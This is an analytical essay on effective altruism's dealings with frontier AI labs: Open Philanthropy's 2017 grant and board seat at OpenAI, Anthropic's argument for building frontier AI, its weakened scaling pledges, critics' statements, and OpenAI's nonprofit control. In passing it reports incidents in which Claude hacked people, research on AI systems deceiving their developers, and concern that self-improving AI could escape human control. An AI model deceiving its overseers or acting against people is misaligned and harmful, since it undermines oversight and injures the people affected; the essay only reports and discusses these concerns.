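OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something larger. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years to spend as it chose. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares. Its published reasoning comes down to seven premises:

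1. AI risk is an outstanding cause, and a funder should be willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect.
2. Labs that employ top researchers and advance the field are likely to be essential to reducing the risk, because they can give safety researchers a place to work, make the subject respectable and shape policy discussions.
3. OpenAI and DeepMind are the two organisations that best fit this description and are explicitly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
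4. The cause matters most if transformative AI arrives within about 20 years. In that case OpenAI will probably have far more influence than groups that work only on reducing risk.
5. Nobody can plan well for events more than ten years away, so a close relationship with an important lab is worth more than any single line of research.
6. OpenAI's leaders share Open Philanthropy's values but start from different assumptions, so the two sides can learn from each other.
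7. OpenAI has other large sources of money, so the grant will not make it dependent on one funder.

Open Philanthropy concluded that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate" from the partnership, and expected these to outweigh whatever OpenAI did with the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to push for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

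The prediction about OpenAI's importance was bold in 2017 and turned out to be right. The claim about shared values has much weaker support. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. It was reassured by a newer statement in which OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technology private when there were safety concerns. Sutskever's email of early 2016 shows that OpenAI's leaders had indeed shifted on this. But a lab can agree that some research should stay private and still disagree with its funder about how much risk to accept or how fast to go.

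Open Philanthropy did not explain why one director among several could change what OpenAI did. It also did not discuss whether $30 million might make dangerous AI arrive sooner, although it had just argued that early arrival was the most worrying case. It said only that general support for OpenAI was likely to be beneficial on its own.

The grant also reversed GiveWell's usual test of room for more funding, which favours charities that can do a lot with extra money. Here, OpenAI's ample funding from other sources counted in its favour. That makes sense if the donor is mainly buying influence, but the grant should then be judged by what Karnofsky achieved on the board, which outsiders cannot see.

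### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Karnofsky eventually took a job.

Open Philanthropy picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It did not name the advisers it had relied on, and it also talked to other labs and safety organisations. Few people would have disputed that OpenAI was a leading lab, but an outsider has good reason to discount the judgement that its leaders had good values, because people tend to believe that about their friends.

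Larks had complained about the same habit before the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI carried similar disclosures, which *2017 ai risk literature review and charity* calls "painful to read", since analysts should not normally share a house with the people they assess. From August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and took down most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives privacy as one reason, and says staff must still declare their ties internally before anyone approves a grant. It also argues that refusing every grant that involved a personal connection would mean passing over some of the best opportunities, which is plausible in a field as small as AI safety was in 2017. But the OpenAI disclosure, one of the few that stayed up, is among the most useful things Open Philanthropy published about the grant, and readers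 can no longer expect the same for later grants.

### Eight times as much as MIRI

Seven months later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of its three-year grant to OpenAI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a much more hesitant decision. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, which it found hard to evaluate. It then received a very positive review of MIRI's logical induction work from an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, but it now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

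Open Philanthropy explained the difference in size between its OpenAI and MIRI grants partly by OpenAI's likely importance and partly by OpenAI's other income. It dislikes supplying too much of any organisation's money, because the organisation may come to answer only to its main funder, and the funder may look responsible for everything the organisation does. A grant of $10 million a year would have made MIRI almost entirely dependent on Open Philanthropy. The MIRI grant also paid for research, while the OpenAI grant was meant to secure a relationship, so the ratio of eight to one is a poor guide to how good Open Philanthropy thought each organisation was.

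Open Philanthropy's approach to endorsement is harder to defend. In 2016 it kept its grant to MIRI small partly because a large one might signal a stronger endorsement than it intended. It raised no such concern about its grant to OpenAI, which was 60 times as large.

It is also unclear whether MIRI would have put the money to better use. In December 2020 it announced that research it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding the projects down. By then Open Philanthropy had given it three more grants for general support, bringing the total to about $14.6 million.

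### How the verdict depends on speed

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the question that Open Philanthropy left out. If the board seat has a 5% chance of changing an important decision at OpenAI, and that change would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, the expected reduction in risk is 5% of 0.2, or 0.01 percentage points.

Suppose also that the $30 million would bring dangerous AI forward by 30 days if OpenAI could not have got the money elsewhere, and that losing 30 days of preparation raises the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If there was, for example, a 90% chance that other funders would have provided the money, the expected speed-up falls from 30 days to three.

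| Chance that others would have supplied the money | Expected speed-up | Added risk (percentage points) | Net reduction in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 days | 0 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 3 days | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 80% | 6 days | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0% | 30 days | 0.050 | −0.040 |

With these numbers, the grant does good only if OpenAI had at least an 80% chance of finding the money elsewhere. It should also do more good than other uses of the $30 million, such as funding MIRI for 17 years at its 2016 rate of spending. If safety groups could have used the money to lower the risk by 0.004 points, that chance would have to be 88% for the grant to do as much good.

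Someone who thinks the seat was twice as valuable, or that a month's delay makes no difference, will get a different answer. The evidence doesn't establish any of these inputs to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't settle whether the grant was good. It does show that two people who agree on the value of the seat can disagree about the grant if their estimates of the timing differ by a few days.

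### Hoffman's objection and the charge of acceleration

The blogger Ben Hoffman criticised the deal within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). He pointed out that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. If OpenAI did not need the money, he reasoned, it must be getting something else in return for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A donor deciding where to give a year later would see it as a recommendation. Open Philanthropy also funded other safety groups, and if they did not speak out about OpenAI's problems, the donor might take their silence for agreement.

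Commenters on Hoffman's post asked for evidence that OpenAI wanted anyone's approval, when it already had famous founders and was hiring successfully. One said she had never heard anybody conclude that OpenAI must be serious about safety because Open Philanthropy was working with it. Hoffman replied that he was worried about people who had not yet started thinking about AI safety.

Another commenter made what seems the better point, that the $1 billion was in pledges, not cash. Musk had given only about $38 million by May 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was roughly $32 million. The $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy was equal to nearly a third of that. So the price of the seat was not nominal, which makes the argument that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money much weaker.

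Hoffman replied that if the grant was large compared with OpenAI's real budget, Open Philanthropy was paying to expand an organisation that made AI more dangerous. Hoffman had already argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that a strong rival would push DeepMind to hurry, whereas a lab with a comfortable lead could stop and check its work. And if neither lab's research led towards superintelligence, OpenAI was still drawing talent and attention away from groups that worked on the real problem. That included the attention of Karnofsky, who would now spend much of his time on OpenAI.

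Several readers thought he had misjudged the field. They argued that Google Brain and the AI labs at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all older than OpenAI, and that DeepMind's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had probably done far more to start a race in Asia than anything OpenAI had published. Researchers who ignored MIRI might also listen to safety warnings from a lab whose other work they admired. These were good replies in 2017, when OpenAI was one lab among several, but they are less convincing now that ChatGPT has set off a race among much larger companies.

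Even if OpenAI did speed AI up, the grant may not have contributed. Someone on Open Philanthropy's side later reviewed messages from 2016, discussed them with Karnofsky, and saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed without the money. Altman had been happy for Open Philanthropy to join but had not pressed it to. On this account, without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. Its original donors might also have given more. If this account is right, the grant's expected speed-up was close to zero, and it may even have delayed OpenAI from turning to investors by some months.

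This account comes from people with a stake in the answer, but it fits what else we know. OpenAI had rich backers who had promised far more than they had paid. One critic replied that frontier research depends partly on luck, so a lab with more money can run more experiments before it has to show investors something impressive. That is true, but the point matters much less if someone else would have paid for the same experiments.

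The endorsement could have mattered more than the money by encouraging people to work at OpenAI. One supporter of the grant guessed that staff with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though he thought most of them would have gone to OpenAI anyway. But if the grant caused even a thirtieth of a six-month speed-up, those six days would cancel the whole benefit in the example above. This rests on a guess, but it suggests that Hoffman was right to look beyond the money, even if he was wrong about how little of it there was.

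### What Karnofsky did with the seat

There is little public evidence of how Karnofsky used his position. According to the person who reviewed the old messages, he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Someone else recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to real improvements, but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing them. This account is second-hand, and even a full one would not show whether OpenAI would have made the same changes without him.

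An answer Karnofsky gave in 2022 is one small sign of the limits of his oversight. When someone asked whether OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements, which stop former staff from criticising a company, he said he did not know and had not signed one. It later emerged that OpenAI did use them. If it was already doing so while he was a director, he had missed something important about how the company treated its critics, even though his job included overseeing governance.

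Open Philanthropy had planned to ask, at the end of the three years, whether its involvement was "tangibly helping OpenAI move towards becoming a positive force for AI safety". Karnofsky's later comments give no clear answer. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal, but that OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents. He said it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, and defended the grant as a way to take part in the company's early decisions.

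One supporter called the grant quite likely the highest-impact one Open Philanthropy had ever made, because influence over OpenAI had cost so little. Seven years after the grant, a critic wrote that nobody involved in it should be allowed near decisions about AI safety again. He argued that anyone could have predicted that a lab with so much money to gain would put safety second. His opponents replied that a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision, and that the purpose had always been to influence OpenAI rather than to speed it up. They are right on the first point, but the profit motive was foreseeable even in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy did not discuss it in its published case for the grant.

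Some defenders of the grant think the mistake was giving up the board seat later without trying to keep it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic, a direct competitor. Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. One commentator has speculated that Karnofsky recommended her as his replacement. If he did, the influence Open Philanthropy gained in 2017 lasted until the dispute over Altman's dismissal.

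## The argument for building frontier AI in order to make it safer

Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI through a seat on its board. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and left to start their own lab in 2021. They relied on the participation argument, which holds that people who worry about AI should build frontier AI themselves, because others will build it anyway and less carefully. Many effective altruists accepted this argument, and some joined Anthropic. Others think that acting on it has made a catastrophe more likely.

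### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and had led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. His sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy. They and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left after a dispute with other executives and founded Anthropic. Some effective altruist donors invested early in the company, and well-known people in the movement encouraged engineers to apply for jobs there.

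Outsiders know little about the dispute. Amodei has denied in interviews that he left over OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He has said his group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that this alone would not make them safe. He thought it was more productive to pursue their own vision with people they trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so his account may be incomplete.

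*Core views on AI safety* (2023) is Anthropic's fullest early account of its purpose. The founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps starting within a decade, and they were not confident that this would go well. They wanted an institution that could work with the largest models and also put safety first. They did not explain why OpenAI, which had large models and a safety team, could not be that institution. This is a gap in the argument, because the need for a careful frontier lab does not by itself justify starting a new one.

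### The five premises

People state the participation argument in different ways, but most versions need something like these premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon, whether or not the people who worry about it take part.
2. Some of the most important safety research needs frontier models.
3. A careful lab at the frontier can set norms that other labs follow, and can help governments write good laws.
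4. One more lab adds little to the race.
5. The lab will keep its safety commitments when they cost it money.

A new frontier lab could bring better research and better norms, and either benefit might be enough to justify building it. But the lab could also speed up the race to develop AI. If it abandons its commitments under pressure, it becomes another competitor with a better reputation than it deserves.

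A lab closer to the frontier has stronger models to study, and its rivals have more reason to copy it, but it also puts more pressure on them to move faster. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is about whether a company can have that influence without adding to the race.

### Was powerful AI coming anyway?

Anthropic's forecast began in the mid-2010s, when some of its future founders noticed that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 they worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Training a model in 2023 still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room to spend more. The founders had wondered whether obstacles such as logical reasoning or image processing would stop progress, but models overcame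 several of them. Anthropic admitted that working on AI might have biased it, but its forecast has held up very well.

The scaling laws predict what happens if somebody spends the money, but not whether anybody will. Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model. Google's leaders, she says, did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Chinese companies also held back until ChatGPT showed that such models could make money. So in 2021 it was reasonable to expect powerful AI eventually, but much less clear that it would arrive as soon without OpenAI's scaling programme.

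In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the idea that AI's future is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. He accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but adds that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

Amodei's position has moved in a similar direction. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower improvement in AI models so that work on the risks could keep up. If companies and governments can slow AI down together, the speed of its development is partly a choice. Amodei can still consistently say that Anthropic cannot stop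 the others by stopping itself, and with several strong labs competing by 2026, that is surely correct. It was less obviously correct when fewer companies were trying to build frontier AI, and the success of the founders' own models is one reason more companies are trying now.

Amodei gives a different defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the chance that building AI ends in disaster depends on what safeguards developers build, how carefully they train their models, and whether they are willing to hold one back, rather than being fixed, as people sometimes imagine. This is persuasive, but it supports joining the race only if the newcomer's care removes more risk than its competition adds.

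### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic gave four reasons for working on the largest models. The worst problems, such as an AI deceiving its developers, might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself by judging its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing people of this will require evidence from large models.

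These reasons are good, and the first has become more convincing as models have improved. But they don't apply to all safety research. Anthropic itself was reverse-engineering small language models at the time, and planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to do harm.

These reasons also support having access to frontier models more than they support owning a company that sells them. Researchers could study another lab's models, as outside evaluators now do to some extent. Anthropic would reply that outsiders see only what a lab lets them see, and that someone has to build the findings into products quickly. Both points have some force, but they would have been equally good reasons to take a senior job at OpenAI, as several of Anthropic's founders had already done.

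A further difficulty comes from Anthropic's own uncertainty about how hard the problem is. It described three scenarios:

- If safety is easy, existing methods are nearly enough, and the company's work matters less.
- If safety is difficult but possible, its research could be decisive.
- If safety is practically impossible, the company's job is to prove it and help the world stop.

Anthropic conceded that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. In such a case, the lab would have nearly built the technology before learning that nobody should build it. The person who had to announce this would also be running a business that depended on continuing to build it. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's essay, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive for a related reason. Founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to speed up, and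 the company had not discussed them.

### The race to the top

Amodei says Anthropic has sought a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. The company would show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, which would force its rivals to compete on safety in what he calls a race to the top.

The best evidence for this argument is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, so that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need much tighter security than a harmless chatbot. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. Anthropic went first and gave them something to copy, but it does not deserve all the credit, because the British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies.

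Anthropic has also influenced legislation. Amodei says it played a key role in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, at a time when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised it as so restrictive of state AI laws that it was not clearly better than no bill at all. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explains in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic had turned its published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Lobbying normally works this way, but a company that helps to write the law can write it to suit itself, even if it also sincerely wants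 the law to make AI safer.

Norms can also spread in the other direction. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers warn about military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral, the French company that came last in the index, objected to the index's approach. Mistral lets customers download and adapt its models, and sees a danger in a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone.

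Other labs have copied Anthropic's documents and procedures, which are fairly easy to adopt. There is much less evidence that they copy restraint that would lose them their competitive position. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf. It is hard to imagine them answering a small research nonprofit, so Anthropic's success did earn it a hearing, but a favourable response does not require them to slow down.

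### The charge that safety researchers sped up the field

The most damaging objection to the participation argument concerns what Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. In Hao's account of OpenAI, Amodei was central to the decision to scale language models quickly. In 2017 one of his teams was training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two results was better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The team started by training a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with, and began working with Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1. Their model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters.

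By 2019 Amodei thought scaling was perhaps the fastest route to artificial general intelligence. He argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the results, so that it would have time to make its models safe while it was ahead. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips still counted as large-scale. Some colleagues recommended a more gradual approach, but Amodei insisted and OpenAI's other leaders backed him. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

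An improved GPT-2 also helped persuade Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft against its $1 billion investment in OpenAI. In January 2020 Amodei, Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, four of Anthropic's seven future co-founders, published the scaling laws with colleagues, which showed every other lab how much improvement it could expect for its money. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and thinks Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

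Defenders have three main replies. The first is that someone else would soon have scaled language models, since Google had invented and published the underlying design. This is partly right. DeepMind put more resources into language models after GPT-3, and researchers at Google and Meta wanted to do the same. But neither Google nor Meta fully committed in the 29 months between GPT-3 going on sale in June 2020 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022, even though the method had been published. They would probably have moved even more slowly if OpenAI had not gone first.

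Amodei's own reason was that a lead would allow time for safety work. The plan required OpenAI to keep its methods private and to wait before selling anything. But his group soon published a paper on how it had built GPT-3, OpenAI began selling access to the model, and much of the group left within months. The lead may have made some safety work possible, but it stayed with OpenAI when they left.

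The last reply is that holding back would have caused problems later. Chips get cheaper every year, so if careful researchers stop scaling, someone may later use all the cheap computing power at once and produce a jump that nobody has prepared for. Gradual progress gives people time to adapt. But this is an argument for gradual scaling, and Amodei chose the biggest jump available even though some colleagues wanted smaller steps.

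Critics make a similar complaint about RLHF, which made language models polite and useful enough to sell. Anthropic maintains that it was safety research, because later methods such as Constitutional AI grew out of it. Both can be true, since research that makes a model do what people want usually also makes it a better product.

Starting Anthropic should be judged separately from scaling GPT-3. At first, the company handled the risk of speeding up AI development well. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It deployed Claude only after publicly available models had narrowed the gap. If it had released Claude first, Anthropic might have started the race that ChatGPT set off that November.

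Anthropic now clearly adds more than a little to the race. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, published a list of the company's actions that seemed to conflict with its warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. The list includes a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude now leading 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. That is a fair defence of his consistency, but racing is the ordinary business of a leading AI company. He also wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company running it is at the frontier. If he is right, Anthropic cannot have the influence it wants while affecting the race as little as the original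 argument assumed.

### Keeping commitments when they cost money

In March 2023 Anthropic said it would soon make commitments that outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, released that autumn, it promised to pause if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This directly answered the worry about incentives, because it bound the company in advance.

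Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists the replacements: a Frontier Safety Roadmap of ambitious but nonbinding goals, regular Risk Reports, outside review in certain cases, and some safeguards that Anthropic now only recommends to the whole industry. In the same month the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Kaplan, by then its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". On this reasoning, a company that pauses alone lets developers who care less about safety take the lead.

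Kaplan may well be right about what a lone pause would achieve. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so the same point applied then. A promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise without ever having made such a pause. The company did change the policy openly, which is better than leaving the promise in place and quietly breaking it.

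The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, describes a vicious cycle in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*: looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic's policy always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors, and that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

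The current policy leaves most decisions to management. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the decision relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks other companies' AI already poses. That claim is the participation argument applied to a single model. Requiring extra approval is sensible because the claim gets easier to make as rivals become more reckless.

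Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it might delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. But on slowing down overall, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own initiative, but will do the rest of what Amodei proposed only if the whole industry does. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

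Amodei answers such criticism with a list of decisions that cost Anthropic money. The company delayed its Mythos model, put strict biological safeguards on its products, refused to sell to companies based in China, and clashed with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But none of these decisions required it to give up its place at the frontier, as the old promise might have.

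Anthropic has also had lapses in openness. Calvin's list includes its letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked people. Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration, not on the model's goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepts the company could have handled it better. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of criticisms on the EA Forum, Anthropic also put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and retreated only after the public criticised OpenAI for the same practice. Outsiders depend on former employees to find out whether a lab keeps its word, so such clauses weaken one of the few checks on it.

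### "Not a safe AI company"

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he complained that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety. His complaint directly challenged the idea that a careful lab improves the race.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* made a much broader attack on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It said that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accused Anthropic of using safety as branding while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concluded that the company is "not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it had joined the coalition, but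 the CAIS newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that CAIS led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include AI safety researchers, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc, both signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said they were united by alarm at a company persuading itself that everyone benefits if it wins.

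The evidence supports some of the charges better than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is a stretch because Kaplan had explained the change to TIME. Mowshowitz's reading of the share registration supports the charge about self-improvement. The record on lobbying is mixed, since the company that drafted the federal bill had also backed SB 53. The signatories don't define or name a safe AI company, so someone could agree with the statement and still think Anthropic is the most careful lab, if they believe every frontier lab is taking unacceptable risks. The participation argument, however, only works if being more careful than the other labs is enough to justify building frontier AI.

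Anthropic has made no publicly known reply to the statement itself, and the closest thing is its earlier defence of its record. After Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which, in February, it had removed the promise to pause. Amodei's October answer to Calvin addresses more of the substance. He wrote that harsh criticism of companies like his was healthy, admitted some mistakes, and said that much of what Calvin disliked followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years.

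The day after the statement, Soares set out his own objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals, but he is certain that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei attempts this in his essays on slowing down, and goes further than most chief executives have. By Soares's standard, the essays are not nearly enough while the company's leaders avoid saying plainly how likely they think a disaster is.

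### Taking a job at a frontier lab

Individuals face a small version of the same decision. A programmer who fears AI can reason that a lab will fill the job anyway, so it may as well go to someone who cares about safety.

The effect of taking a job at an AI lab depends on who would otherwise take it. If the next-best candidate would do 90% as much work, someone who takes a job making models more capable adds only a tenth of a person's work to the race, and someone who takes a safety job adds only a tenth of a person's work to safety. It would be inconsistent to discount the harm for this reason but not the benefit. The safety job makes a bigger difference mainly if good safety researchers are so scarce that the lab would otherwise hire someone much worse, or nobody.

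For years, 80,000 Hours recommended jobs at frontier labs as one way to work on AI risk, but its advice became more guarded and depended more on the specific role. In 2022 it published anonymous answers from people in the field, who disagreed about whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance AI capabilities. In its 2023 guide to working at leading labs, it said jobs there could be very valuable, but warned that some could do substantial harm and that readers should probably avoid certain roles altogether.

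Events at OpenAI then cast doubt on this advice. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned, and Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products. Journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. In July Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He thought OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless for effective altruist organisations to keep sending it talented people, even if a few individuals might still have good reasons to work there. He also favoured removing Anthropic, but thought the case was less clear.

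Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed with much of the criticism and said he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. After the news in May, 80,000 Hours had limited its OpenAI listings to jobs directly concerned with safety or information security, and he still thought people could do important work in them.

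The narrower list makes sense if the jobs are what they appear to be. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, whoever built it. But a job seeker cannot easily tell from an advertisement whether a safety team has any power to delay a product, and the resignations at OpenAI had just shown that even the leaders of such a team might conclude that it had none. A respected safety team also helps a lab recruit and reassure the public, even if managers ignore the team's advice. Barnes could list the jobs without meaning to endorse them, but readers who trusted 80,000 Hours to choose jobs that do good were likely to see the listings as an endorsement.

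## A charity that controls a company: OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

Managers can overrule a lab's safety staff, but at OpenAI the directors of a charity could dismiss the managers. From 2017, at least one of those directors usually had close ties to effective altruism.

A charity controls a company when it has the legal right to choose who runs the company, even if it does not own most of it or receive most of the profits. OpenAI's nonprofit had no more than a half interest in the business it controlled after 2019, yet its board could remove the chief executive without asking investors or staff. To have control in practice, directors must also be able to keep such a decision in force. They need to know what the company is doing, and they need staff and funders who will stay after a decision they dislike. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated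 him within five days.

### Why OpenAI began as a nonprofit

Altman's June 2015 plan already separated control of the technology from financial reward. A foundation would own the technology, and a few people would decide how to use it for the good of the world. Researchers would receive shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm Altman ran, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. On 20 November he sent Musk a more specific version. OpenAI would be a Delaware nonprofit, and its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

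Musk replied the same day that the structure did not seem optimal. He thought combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock confused people's incentives, and wrote: "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, its reply to his lawsuit.

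Musk did not explain what the parallel nonprofit would do. A charity set up alongside a company cannot give it orders unless the charity also holds voting shares. He agreed to the nonprofit even though his version would have made it easier to raise money, probably with less legal protection for the mission.

Being a nonprofit helped OpenAI recruit idealists, but it also meant OpenAI had no shares to offer them. In February 2016 its standard offer to a new researcher was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. OpenAI made an exception for Sutskever, whom it paid more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filings, cited in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019).

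### Money and control, 2017 and 2018

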